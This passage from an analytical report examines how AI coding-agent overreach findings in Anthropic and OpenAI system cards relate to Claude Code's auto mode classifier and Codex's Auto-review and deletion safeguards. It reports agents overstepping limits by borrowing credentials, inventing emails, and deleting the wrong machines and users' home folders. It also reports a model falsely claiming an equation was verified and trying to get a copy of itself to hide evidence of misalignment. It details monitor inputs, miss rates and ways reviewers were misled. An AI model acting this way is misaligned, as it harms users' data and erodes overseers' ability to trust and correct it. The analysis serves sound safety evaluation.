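The other section, 6.2.3.3, describes a controlled test in a graphical interface, where the model clicks and types as a person would. Anthropic gave the model tasks and altered the environment to make them impossible. A careful agent would report the problem. Anthropic counted a run as over-eager if the model got around the obstacle without asking.

When the email Opus 4.6 was supposed to forward did not exist, the model sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it. When Anthropic told it to tag an issue in a nonexistent repository, it created the repository and an issue to tag. It often got past broken web pages by running code behind them, although its instructions allowed only the graphical interface.

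Opus 4.6 did such things more often than earlier models and, unlike them, continued even when the standing instructions discouraged it. Anthropic charted the rates but did not state them in the text. An unofficial summary of its later card for Claude Mythos Preview gives figures for Opus 4.6. According to the page *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model "hacked" 24% of graphical tasks under neutral instructions, and *Section 4a* gives 31.6% under instructions against hacking. These may not be the February rates. The summary's results for Opus 4.6 on impossible coding tasks differ from those in the original card, so Anthropic had probably changed its tests or scoring.

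The February results looked much better for coding. Anthropic wrote more than a hundred realistic scenarios and had Opus 4.5 grade each run from 1 to 10 on qualities such as honesty and safety. Opus 4.6 was more careful than its predecessor about force pushes, bulk deletions and other destructive actions. Telling it to check with the user when uncertain noticeably improved its safety score.

These results are compatible with the incidents if the model's extra initiative consisted mostly of borrowing credentials and working around obstacles. But section 6.2.3.3 is an odd citation for a coding product, because the test that showed more overreach involved graphical interfaces, while the coding test showed fewer reckless actions.

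Anthropic wrote that these problems did not reach a level that affected its decision to deploy the model. It also wrote that prompting fixed some of the excess initiative in coding and that it had changed Claude Code to reduce this behavior. It did not describe the changes, which were probably new standing instructions. The card explicitly links them to the finding but does not indicate that they altered a permission.

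### Reasons for building the mode

Anthropic opens the auto mode post with a different problem, which is that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic was concerned that people who approve so many requests stop paying attention. Some users had already turned off every check with the "--dangerously-skip-permissions" option. A sandbox was safer but took work to configure, and tasks that needed the network or the host computer broke its isolation. Anthropic meant auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise skip permission checks.

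The post then gives three examples of overreach from Anthropic's internal incident log. Besides the deletion of remote branches, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributed all three to overeagerness and wrote that it had documented "this pattern" in sections 6.2.1 and 6.2.3.3 of the Opus 4.6 card.

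None of the three examples matches any of the five incidents in the card. The log may still include those incidents, since both documents draw on misbehaviour that Anthropic noticed in internal use. Alternatively, the log's examples may come from older models.

Anthropic says it tuned the classifier to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had "specific examples of this behavior from internal model testing". Unlike the explanations of Codex's network limits and Chrome's confirmations, this reason is based on evidence of what the models had done.

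### From a proposed action to a decision

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code has a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and runs them without review. It also follows the user's allow rules, but when the user enters auto mode, it suspends rules broad enough to permit almost any code, such as a rule allowing every shell command or every Python script. Many users had written such rules to avoid prompts. If these rules stayed active, the commands most capable of doing damage would bypass the classifier.

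Narrow allow rules, such as one for running a project's tests, still apply. According to Anthropic's current documentation, even these can let through a destructive command if it includes an option the user did not anticipate. Users can now send nearly all shell commands to the classifier instead.

Edits to files inside the project also pass without review, because the user can inspect them through version control. This is reasonable for committed work, but version control is less help with uncommitted changes, which an agent could overwrite with an ordinary edit.

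Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project and tasks the agent delegates to other agents. The first stage outputs one word, block or allow, and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs; otherwise, the second stage reads the same material, reasons about it and makes the final decision. The first stage allows most actions, so the slower second stage seldom runs.

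After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the decision. When a block is a mistake, the agent therefore usually has to try only once more, and the user isn't interrupted. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user for input. In sessions without a user, it ends the process.

A separate scanner checks files, web pages and command results for prompt injection before the agent reads them, and attaches a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take control.

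### Deciding what the user authorised

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations because an agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming the user had already agreed. It removed the results because attackers hide instructions in them.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when it also read the explanations and results. When it read only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested, because it couldn't tell a requested deletion from an unwanted one without the user's messages.

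The classifier first compares the action with more than twenty block rules, which cover irreversible destruction, sending data to outsiders, weakening security and bypassing review. It then checks for an exception, such as installing software that the project already lists. Finally, it takes into account what the user asked for, and treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it.

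In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. The deletion is destructive and hard to reverse, so it falls under a block rule, and no exception covers it. The user did not mention the remote server or approve a list of branches, so the classifier should block the command. The agent could still show the user the list and ask for approval.

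In another example from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar-looking name on a shared cluster. The classifier should block this too, because the job might belong to someone else.

Under the more precise test now in Anthropic's documentation, the user's message must directly and specifically describe the action. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a forced push, but "force-push this branch" does. The documentation also describes a category of rules that no request can override, including the built-in rule against sending data out.

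Another model helps only if it is better than the agent at working out what the user meant. Qu and colleagues describe the deletion of the password file in their experiment as a failure to do this. The agent in that trial was Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the same model that ran the classifier when Anthropic released auto mode.

Anthropic reports in the system card for Sonnet 4.6 that the model was even more over-eager than Opus 4.6 in the graphical tests. When asked to fetch Slack messages during its internal pilot, it searched for login tokens and for a key to decrypt browser cookies. However, instructions against overreach easily corrected its behaviour in the graphical tests, whereas they had failed to correct that of Opus 4.6. As a classifier, the model has detailed instructions about overreach and no task of its own to finish, so it may well be more careful when judging actions than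 when acting as an agent.

### Anthropic's test results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code, its set of 52 real overeager actions, and exfiltration attempts it generated. Exfiltration means sending private data to an outside destination.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions, wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
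| 52 real overeager actions, missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts, missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced wrongful blocks from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 actions, but it more than doubled the share of overeager actions that got through. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because the first stage alone would have blocked actions so often that it brought back the interruptions the mode was supposed to remove.

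In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission for a forced push. In other cases, it treated approval of one earlier action as permission for similar ones. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

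Anthropic did not report how common overeager actions are, so the miss rate alone cannot show how many accidents to expect. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, then in 10,000 actions the classifier would miss about two of the ten overeager ones and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones. Most blocks would then be mistakes, and a user might come to distrust them.

### How much 52 cases can show

A miss rate of 17% is about nine of the 52 actions. If those 52 were a random sample of overeager actions, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 9% to 30%. The same calculation gives much narrower intervals for the other two results because their sets are larger. The intervals are about 0.3% to 0.5% for wrongful blocks and 4% to 7% for missed exfiltration attempts, though real attempts may differ from synthetic ones.

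The first stage's 6.6% does not equal a whole number of the 52 actions, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Repeated runs make the result for those actions more stable but don't test any new kinds of overreach.

The 52 actions were not a random sample either, because they all came from Anthropic's own employees and someone or something had noticed each one. Overreach that nobody noticed may be subtler and harder for a classifier to catch.

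Anthropic also tuned the system's first stage on this set, and the results influenced its choice of what the classifier should read. Systems tend to do better on the cases their designers worked with, so the miss rate on new cases could be higher. The confidence interval does not account for this. Anthropic said it would keep expanding the set.

The test cannot show whether the classifier is better than a person. It includes some actions only because an employee refused them, so a person had already caught all of those. Anthropic later compared the classifier with people more directly in a study with paid testers.

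Even so, 52 cases are enough to compare the classifier with skipping all permission checks, which was the comparison that mattered most in March. Skipping the checks blocks none of these actions, while even a classifier that missed 30% would stop most of them. The set is too small to show whether a new version with a 12% miss rate is really an improvement, and it offers little reassurance to someone who already reads every request carefully.

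### Authorised commands with hidden effects

Anthropic's misses mostly involved actions that the user had not clearly requested. Auto mode can also fail when the user requests the exact command but does not know everything it does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval systems for coding agents, describes two such cases.

In the first case, a user told the agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. The tool also replaced the project's source code with a comment, but it was a compiled program, so the agent could not simply read it as text. In the second case, a command for updating a database also dropped three of its tables. Auto mode allowed both commands. Anthropic's rules require the classifier to judge an action's real effect, but that effect may not be clear from the command's name. A person approving each command might have made the same mistake.

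The researchers' own system first runs a command in a sandbox, then gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. In the database case, the report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The reviewer blocked both commands, and the agent used the reviewer's reasons to find safe alternatives. In the database case, the agent backed up the database and ran only the update script. In the other, it copied the source files itself.

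The same reviewer typically took 3.2 seconds to decide with the report and 3.3 seconds without it, and the report raised the cost per task from $0.017 to $0.019. The approach works best for changes to local files and databases. Sending an email or deleting a branch on a real server would be harder to rehearse.

### The first release

Anthropic first offered auto mode as a research preview to customers on its Team plan, with access for Enterprise and API users to follow within days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reports that an administrator had to approve it first. Anthropic's announcement describes a less strict arrangement, in which the mode was off by default in the desktop app and administrators could disable it in the terminal. Developers in the terminal had to enable auto mode with a command and then select it.

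Auto mode's initial settings were fairly cautious. They blocked forced pushes, mass deletions in cloud storage, production deployments and downloaded scripts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*. The classifier trusted only the current project and its configured remote servers. Help Net Security reported that it treated even a company's own cloud storage as external until an administrator added it to the settings.

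Auto mode tightened the limits for users who had been skipping permissions and loosened them for those who had been approving each action. Anthropic acknowledged that it was arguably a step backwards for users who reviewed every action carefully, and said that it did not replace such review on high-stakes systems. The company also continued to recommend isolated environments. Approving each action remained the default.

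### Grading the connection

Anthropic explicitly linked the pilot incidents in section 6.2.1 to auto mode's classifier by citing the section when it described the behaviour that the classifier should stop. The dates are consistent with this link. The first version of the card, published seven weeks before the post, already described the over-eagerness in graphical tasks, and Anthropic's list of later corrections includes no change to the overreach findings.

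The citation of section 6.2.3.3 is weaker support. The test in that section may show a general tendency to work around obstacles, but Anthropic measured it in a setting that Claude Code's auto mode does not address. Anthropic also does not use the rate from that test to explain the classifier.

Auto mode had more than one cause. User demand best explains why Anthropic wanted fewer permission prompts, and internal incidents explain much of what the classifier looks for. The system card may only have made some of those incidents public, in which case it was not a separate cause. If the Opus 4.6 pilot had gone perfectly, users would still have been approving 93% of requests or skipping the checks. Anthropic would probably have built some form of auto mode anyway, perhaps with more attention to attackers and less to overeager agents.

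The rating for a change in the default permission is "no link found", based on the card, the launch announcement and the engineering post, which date from February 5 to March 25, 2026. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans only in August. In March, it could have responded to the borrowed tokens with a narrower rule for everyone, such as requiring approval before an agent uses a credential that its user did not provide. Instead, it put a defence against that behaviour into auto mode, so the defence protected only people who chose that mode.

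## Codex: automatic review and the GPT-5.6 file deletions, April to August 2026

In late April 2026, a month after Anthropic first released auto mode, OpenAI also began using a second model to review approval prompts in Codex. In June it reported that its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond users' instructions more often than the previous one. OpenAI released the model generally in July and announced no tighter default for Codex in the system card. Within about a week, users were complaining that Sol had deleted their files, and OpenAI strengthened Codex's checks on deletion commands. The company appears not to have acted on its own warning until people lost data, though OpenAI says most of the losses happened to people who had switched off protections that Codex turns on by default.

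### A second agent at the edge of the sandbox

Before April, Codex users mainly chose between the default sandbox, with a prompt for each step outside it, and full access mode, which had no sandbox or prompts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explained why OpenAI wanted another option. The prompts frustrated users, who then weakened their own protection. Some switched to full access. A "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI had written a rule that let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, and one user had pre-approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off. Others approved commands they did not fully understand, because they were tired of reviewing them or lacked the expertise.

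With Auto-review, the agent works in the same sandbox with the same limits, but a second agent, instead of the user, reviews its requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" in its documentation page *Auto-review*. The reviewer reads a shortened record of the session, including the user's messages, the agent's updates and its tool output, and can look up missing facts with read-only checks. It then weighs what the user asked for against the harm the action could do.

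After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and has to find a safer approach or ask the user. Codex stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse it.

OpenAI's reviewer receives more context than Anthropic's classifier, from which Anthropic withheld the agent's explanations and the results of its commands. OpenAI includes tool output and the agent's visible updates, and leaves out only its hidden reasoning. The extra context should help the reviewer judge an unfamiliar command, but it also gives an attacker more ways to influence the decision. OpenAI's red-teamers found cases where they could mislead Auto-review into approving commands, though Trębacz and colleagues do not trace those cases to any particular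 input.

### Test results for the reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's own agents. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. In the default mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask, so the user faced three interruptions instead of 720.

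OpenAI also tested the reviewer before using it internally.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved requests that users had also approved | 99.1% |
| Refused synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Refused synthetic prompt-injection attacks: running hostile code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% |
| Refused synthetic prompt-injection attacks of all types, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% |

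The 99.1% figure measures convenience. OpenAI took requests that users had approved in real sessions in March 2026 and counted how often the reviewer approved them too. If those users approved requests out of habit, the reviewer's agreement with them doesn't prove that its judgement is good.

The reviewer missed nearly one in ten overeager actions. Anthropic's classifier had missed 17%, but Anthropic tested 52 real actions and OpenAI used invented ones, so the two results do not show which system is better. The reviewer did worse once the attacks included destructive deletions (last row of the table), which is relevant to what happened in July. OpenAI said the reviewer mostly let through cases that were not very serious, and that its own researchers often agreed with the reviewer's decisions.

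Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against scheming. A model hiding its intentions could word a harmful request to look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

OpenAI wrote that the test results gave it enough confidence to use Auto-review internally. As with Claude in Chrome, the developer cited an evaluation of a control as a reason to interrupt users less. The April post and the documentation cite no finding that a Codex model tended to overreach, so this report rates Auto-review "no link found" for propensity findings. OpenAI introduced it because of user frustration and the security problems that frustration caused. Auto-review tightened the limits for users who switched from full access and loosened them for users who had been reading each request. In April it was an alternative to the default mode, which stayed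 in place.

### The warning about GPT-5.6

OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a limited preview in late June, while it worked with the US government on wider availability. In the preview's system card, OpenAI listed overreach among the most important things to know about the model. *GPT-5.6 Sol Cheats the Test* (Vaughan, 2026) quoted the main examples on June 29, so Codex users could read about the problem ten days before the date on the general release's card, July 9. That card, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), covers Sol, the most capable model, and two smaller ones, Terra and Luna. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, "though absolute rates remain low".

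The evidence came from OpenAI's simulations of its employees' coding sessions. GPT-5.5 and Sol each continued every session from the same point, while another model simulated the tools' responses. That model had a copy of the code as it was during the original session, a database of earlier tool responses, and a record of what had happened next in the original session.

To check how realistic the simulations were, OpenAI gave Sol a real session and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. Sol picked the simulation 42% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. A monitoring model then read each continuation, including the agent's reasoning, and graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

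The finding concerns severity 3, which OpenAI defines as behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". OpenAI's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without approval, disabling a monitoring system and uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had not seen Sol take any.

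Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, but it is hard to say by how much because OpenAI gives the rates only in a chart. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-5.6*, read the chart as showing 0.25% for circumventing restrictions alone, and called one case in 400 "actually kind of a lot".

OpenAI graded one turn per session, so its rate is per turn, and even a low rate adds up for a heavy user. If Zvi read the chart correctly and each turn had the same independent risk, the chance of at least one such action in 1,000 turns would be about 92%. This figure is only an illustration, since OpenAI's employees use its models differently from its customers. OpenAI described the simulation as better evidence about internal risk than about the risk to outside users.

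The direction of the change is more reliable than its size, because OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored its employees' real use of Sol. OpenAI suspected that the model's greater persistence partly explained the increase, especially at the highest reasoning settings, which its staff use widely. Standing instructions that stressed persistence could make the problem worse. OpenAI also wrote that misbehaving coding agents tended to treat an action as allowed unless it was explicitly and unambiguously prohibited.

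### Virtual machines and borrowed credentials

In one internal case, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, which are simulated computers on a server. Sol could not find their names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking. It shut down programs running there and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be gone, and stopped when the user objected. The case closely resembles the one in Anthropic's incident log in which an agent tried to cancel the job whose name looked most like its user's.

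In another case, a job on a remote computer could not read its files in cloud storage. Sol searched hidden folders on the local machine for saved credentials, copied a file of access tokens and two others to the remote computer, and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the work running but had not authorised it to move credentials between machines. Staff who tried out Claude Opus 4.6 had reported much the same behaviour five months earlier.

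OpenAI's remaining example is one of deception. Sol edited a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it had not.

OpenAI told METR, which evaluated Sol, about internal incidents that included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR (2026) thought it a good sign that OpenAI had detected and reported this behaviour. It added that a later model with far fewer visible problems might be more worrying, because it could have learned to avoid detection.

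According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Sol ordinary tasks along with an unwanted action to carry out in secret. Monitors that saw only Sol's actions were much less reliable than monitors that could also read its reasoning. This bears directly on Auto-review, which does not read the agent's hidden reasoning. However, Auto-review sees more than actions alone, and most overeager agents do not try to hide what they are doing, so the result mainly supports OpenAI's own warning about scheming.

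### A lower score for avoiding data loss

OpenAI also ran its destructive-action test on the new models. The second row of the table counts only attempts in which the model finished the task and left the user's data alone.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided overwriting data | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Avoided it and finished correctly | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

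OpenAI described Sol's score as slightly lower but still strong. Zvi called it "a scary place to see performance going backwards". Without the number of tasks or a margin of error, the five-point drop is modest evidence that Sol was more careless.

OpenAI explained alongside the scores that it had tested and deployed earlier models with additional instructions meant to prevent overwriting. It had trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting on their own, so that they could act more independently without "extra cautious prompting". The earlier scores, including the 88% for GPT-5.3-Codex, therefore probably reflect both the instructions and the training.

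OpenAI thus stopped relying on a precaution in the harness's instructions for a model it had found more prone to overreach. It was sensible to rely on training instead, since a habit learned in training stays with the model in every product. But the results show no gain in safety from the change. They also cannot show that the old instructions would have prevented the July losses, because the test covers edits and data that testers place in the agent's working environment, and the worst July losses reached far beyond a project folder.

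### Protections at launch

According to the July 9 card, OpenAI tried to reduce the risk of unwanted actions by training the models not to overwrite data and to follow a written policy on when to ask for confirmation while using a computer. Sol asked for confirmation in 93% of general cases that called for it, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI told users of GPT-5.6 as a coding agent that it was important to supervise the work, particularly over long sessions, and said that reducing overreach was a major focus of its research for future models.

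Most of the new safeguards were meant to protect against people who want help with weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content, more monitoring of accounts, and special access for vetted researchers. None of these would help a programmer whose agent deletes the wrong machine.

None of the listed measures narrowed what Codex may do by default. The overreach finding is therefore rated "no link found" for default permissions at launch. This rating is based on the July 9 card and does not cover the Codex changelog.

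OpenAI could reply that the default was already strict, since a March 11 copy of its documentation, *Codex*, lists the sandbox, the network block and the approval policy as defaults. OpenAI's main new request to users in July was to supervise the agent. Zvi objected that users were supervising less and less, and added, "That's the whole idea." OpenAI had released Auto-review so that people could leave Codex running without watching it.

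### The July deletions

*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the first reports of deleted files to July 14. Matt Shumer, an investor, wrote on X that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, then reported losing his entire production database. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* says he was using full access mode and quotes him as writing that no other model had ever done this to him.

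On July 16, Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's engineering lead for Codex, gave the results of an investigation into "a handful of reports" of deleted files (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the deletions most commonly happened when the user had turned on full access mode and was running Codex without the sandbox or Auto-review. By his account, the model tried to point a setting called HOME to a temporary folder, and then deleted the user's home folder by mistake.

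The HOME setting holds the location of a user's personal folder, which on most computers contains nearly everything the user has made. A command that includes "$HOME" acts on whatever location the setting holds at that moment. An agent could make this mistake by changing the setting for a single command and assuming that the change lasts. A later command to clean up "$HOME" would then erase the user's real folder instead of the temporary one. Sottiaux did not say whether the deletions happened this way.

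The default sandbox would have prevented most of the damage, because a home folder normally lies outside the project. But if the project was inside the home folder, the same command could still have reached the project's files, which the agent had permission to delete. Auto-review would have helped only if the agent had asked to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's documentation explains that the reviewer has nothing to review when a user turns approvals off.

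The explanation fits Shumer's case better than Lemos's. A mistake about the home folder could destroy a database stored there, but not one on a remote server. Sottiaux wrote only that the mistake was the most common pattern, so Lemos's loss may have had another cause. If his database was on a remote server, the default block on network access would have stopped the agent from reaching it without approval. Replit's separate databases work in a similar way.

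The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* connects these deletions to the system card, where OpenAI had described a model that carries out destructive actions instead of asking. The connection is fair but loose. Sol clearly overreached when it deliberately chose three virtual machines other than the ones the user had named. But it apparently erased a home folder while trying to remove something temporary, which is closer to the failed file move in Gemini CLI. OpenAI had also warned of agents that were careless with actions that could destroy things beyond the task, and that warning describes the July deletions well.

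### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Sottiaux said OpenAI would update the "developer message", guide more users towards safer permission modes and add safeguards to the harness, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), which reproduces part of an InfoWorld article. He also promised a detailed post-mortem within days. The Decoder reported the first of these measures as an update to OpenAI's developer documentation, but a developer message is part of the instructions the harness gives the model. OpenAI was therefore returning to written instructions as a defence against data loss, a week after publishing its reasons for relying on them less.

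Vaughan reports that version 0.144.5 of the Codex harness, released the same day, July 16, recognised more forms of forced deletion and gave clearer reasons when it rejected a command. Codex already looked for the usual deletion command, "rm -rf". The new version also caught that command with its options written separately or spelled out in full, and some commands that build a deletion indirectly.

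That release may not have addressed the cause of the losses. If Codex already recognised the usual command, either the agent had written its deletions in some other way or the check did not stop them in full access mode. Recognising more forms of the command helps only in the first case. Like any rule that matches the text of a command, it can also miss deletions if the agent writes a short program that deletes files without using "rm".

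OpenAI made a more fundamental change by August 20. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which cites The Decoder, reports that Codex now verifies what a deletion command will delete before running it. 0dev's *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* describes an instruction not to reuse system settings such as HOME, stronger automatic checks on high-risk deletions, and further reinforcement learning. Both accounts are brief and secondhand, so the details of the fix are less certain than its general nature. The most important detail to confirm is whether the check works in full access mode, where most of the losses occurred.

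Checking what a command will delete is a better control than checking the command against a list. In the July cases, the command may have been ordinary, but it targeted the wrong location. A harness that works out the real location first can refuse to delete a home folder or the root of a drive, even when the model has misidentified the target.

The new safeguards have a stated link to the July losses, because Sottiaux promised them in his account of those losses. The incident led to tighter harness instructions and product controls, with retraining added by August. The safeguards have only a matched link to the June overreach finding, because they followed it and target one of the behaviours it covers, but Sottiaux's statement, as the press quoted it, does not mention the system card. No link was found between a change in Codex's default permissions and either the finding or the losses,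 based on the July 9 card, Sottiaux's quoted statement and the two accounts of the August fix.

A test version of Codex dated August 20 removed an optional permission setting, the "untrusted" approval policy, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.149.0-alpha.4* (2026). Nothing in the log links the removal to the file deletions, so it is rated "timing only".

### Reports before and after July

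Codex had deleted users' files before GPT-5.6 existed. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a user in Australia reported that on March 7 the agent had emptied a project and erased files from the desktop and several other folders. The user was running GPT-5.4 in full access mode and called it "another confirmed case" of a known problem. OpenAI therefore had at least one public report of such a loss four months before Sottiaux's explanation, and Sol's tendency to overreach cannot have been the only cause of the deletions.

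Complaints continued after July 16. A Windows user reported that on August 12 a deletion had spread from a project to the root of the C: drive and the folder that holds installed programs. By mid-September another user had complained that Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, had deleted more than 150 gigabytes of files. These are unverified accounts by single users, and the August deletion came about a week before the first news of the target check. They are weak evidence that the fix failed, but they suggest that the July 16 measures had not ended the problem.

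It would help to know which permission mode each of these users had chosen. If some were using the default sandbox, the explanation that people had removed their own protection would not account for all the deletions.

### An unused warning or disabled defaults

The case against OpenAI is that it had evidence of the risk before July 9. In April it wrote that its prompts were driving users to full access mode, where nothing in the environment would block a harmful action. In June it found that its new model was more likely to take destructive actions nobody had requested. Together, these findings implied that users in full access mode, who had the least protection, were about to get a model that required more safeguards. OpenAI mostly advised customers to supervise the model, and it strengthened the harness only after users had lost files.

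In OpenAI's defence, it already offered the protection that these users lacked. The sandbox was the default, and Auto-review had been available for almost three months to people who could not tolerate the approval prompts. A stricter default would not have helped anyone who had deliberately switched away from it. Full access also has legitimate uses, such as on a disposable virtual machine that contains nothing of value, and removing it would push some customers towards a rival's product.

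This defence explains why OpenAI had no reason to change the default permissions, but not why full access mode lacked a reliable check against deleting a home folder. Such a check blocks almost nothing a user would want, and it does not require knowing whether the cause is overreach, a mistake or an attack. OpenAI seems to have accepted this point, since Sottiaux wrote that the deletions were not how the system should behave "even when a user operates the model in full-access mode".

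Engineers would probably not have predicted the HOME mistake from the June finding alone, since none of the published examples resembles it, but they had enough reason before July to add a check on deletion targets. In the virtual machine case, Sol had deleted things without confirming that they were the right ones, and the March report had shown how far a deletion could spread in full access mode. OpenAI could have made the check a condition of offering Sol in full access mode.

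## Auto mode becomes Claude Code's default, August to October 2026

Three weeks after Codex users began reporting lost files, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would stop asking most subscribers to approve each action. New sessions would instead start in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Auto mode had been optional since March. Anthropic supported the change with an unusual amount of published evidence, most of it about how well the classifier and human reviewers catch dangerous commands, and much less about how often Claude attempts them.

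### Who got the new default, and when

Anthropic announced on August 7, 2026 that auto mode would become Claude Code's default, and the change took effect on August 14 for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode had left preview on July 10, according to a note Anthropic added to its March announcement. Enterprise customers, and developers who used Claude through its API or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, still had to opt in. Anthropic planned to make auto mode their default within about a month, once their administrators had reviewed the change.

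The wider switch came with version 2.1.283. According to Anthropic's late November documentation, the new default applies to every plan and provider, in the terminal and the VS Code editor. That version already appeared in an October copy of Anthropic's configuration guide in connection with Enterprise plans and API keys, so business customers probably got the new default by October, somewhat later than planned.

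Organisations that use Claude Code's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode. Unattended automated runs also start in manual mode, and in these Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance. Before version 2.1.302, some of these runs could start in auto mode. Anthropic gave no reason for tightening this default.

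On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It said the test results in its August post applied only to Claude Code. The October change therefore had less published support than the August one, since a classifier that judges shell commands well may be worse at judging emails or shared documents.

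Users who had made bypass mode their default, which skips nearly all checks, kept it and at most saw a one-time question about switching to auto mode. Users who had never set a default and had been approving actions one by one switched automatically, which let the agent do more without their approval.

Auto mode tightened a limit for some other users. In June, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed nearly anything. Together that is about half of users if the percentages cover all active terminal users, or about a quarter if they cover only those who had written a rule. Auto mode suspends these broad rules, so the classifier now reviews commands that used to run unchecked.

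### One planted command per session

For Anthropic's main study, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to write code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's on the same commands.

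The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
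| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If Claude Code had required approval from both the tester and the classifier, it would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone, and missed the other 110. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat.

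With this many sessions, chance is a minor concern, since a simple 95% confidence interval for the testers' rate runs from about 12% to 16%. The bigger concern is that the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Programmers might check a command more carefully if it affected a database their job depended on. On the other hand, the testers knew they were in an evaluation, which may have made them more careful than usual.

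Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study can't distinguish people who are reliably careful from those who happened to be looking. Anthropic, which commissioned the study and sells the product, did not say how many different commands the vendor used or how often auto mode wrongly blocked harmless actions in the same sessions. If the vendor reused a few commands many times, the 89% figure would be a less reliable guide to other commands.

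The choice of "clearly dangerous" commands probably favoured the classifier too. In March, it performed worst on actions that resembled something the user had asked for, and a planted command is less likely to resemble a user's request.

These flaws are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as the catch rate of programmers in general, but they seem unlikely to reverse the gap of about 75 percentage points for a typical user.

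### Flagged sessions from real work

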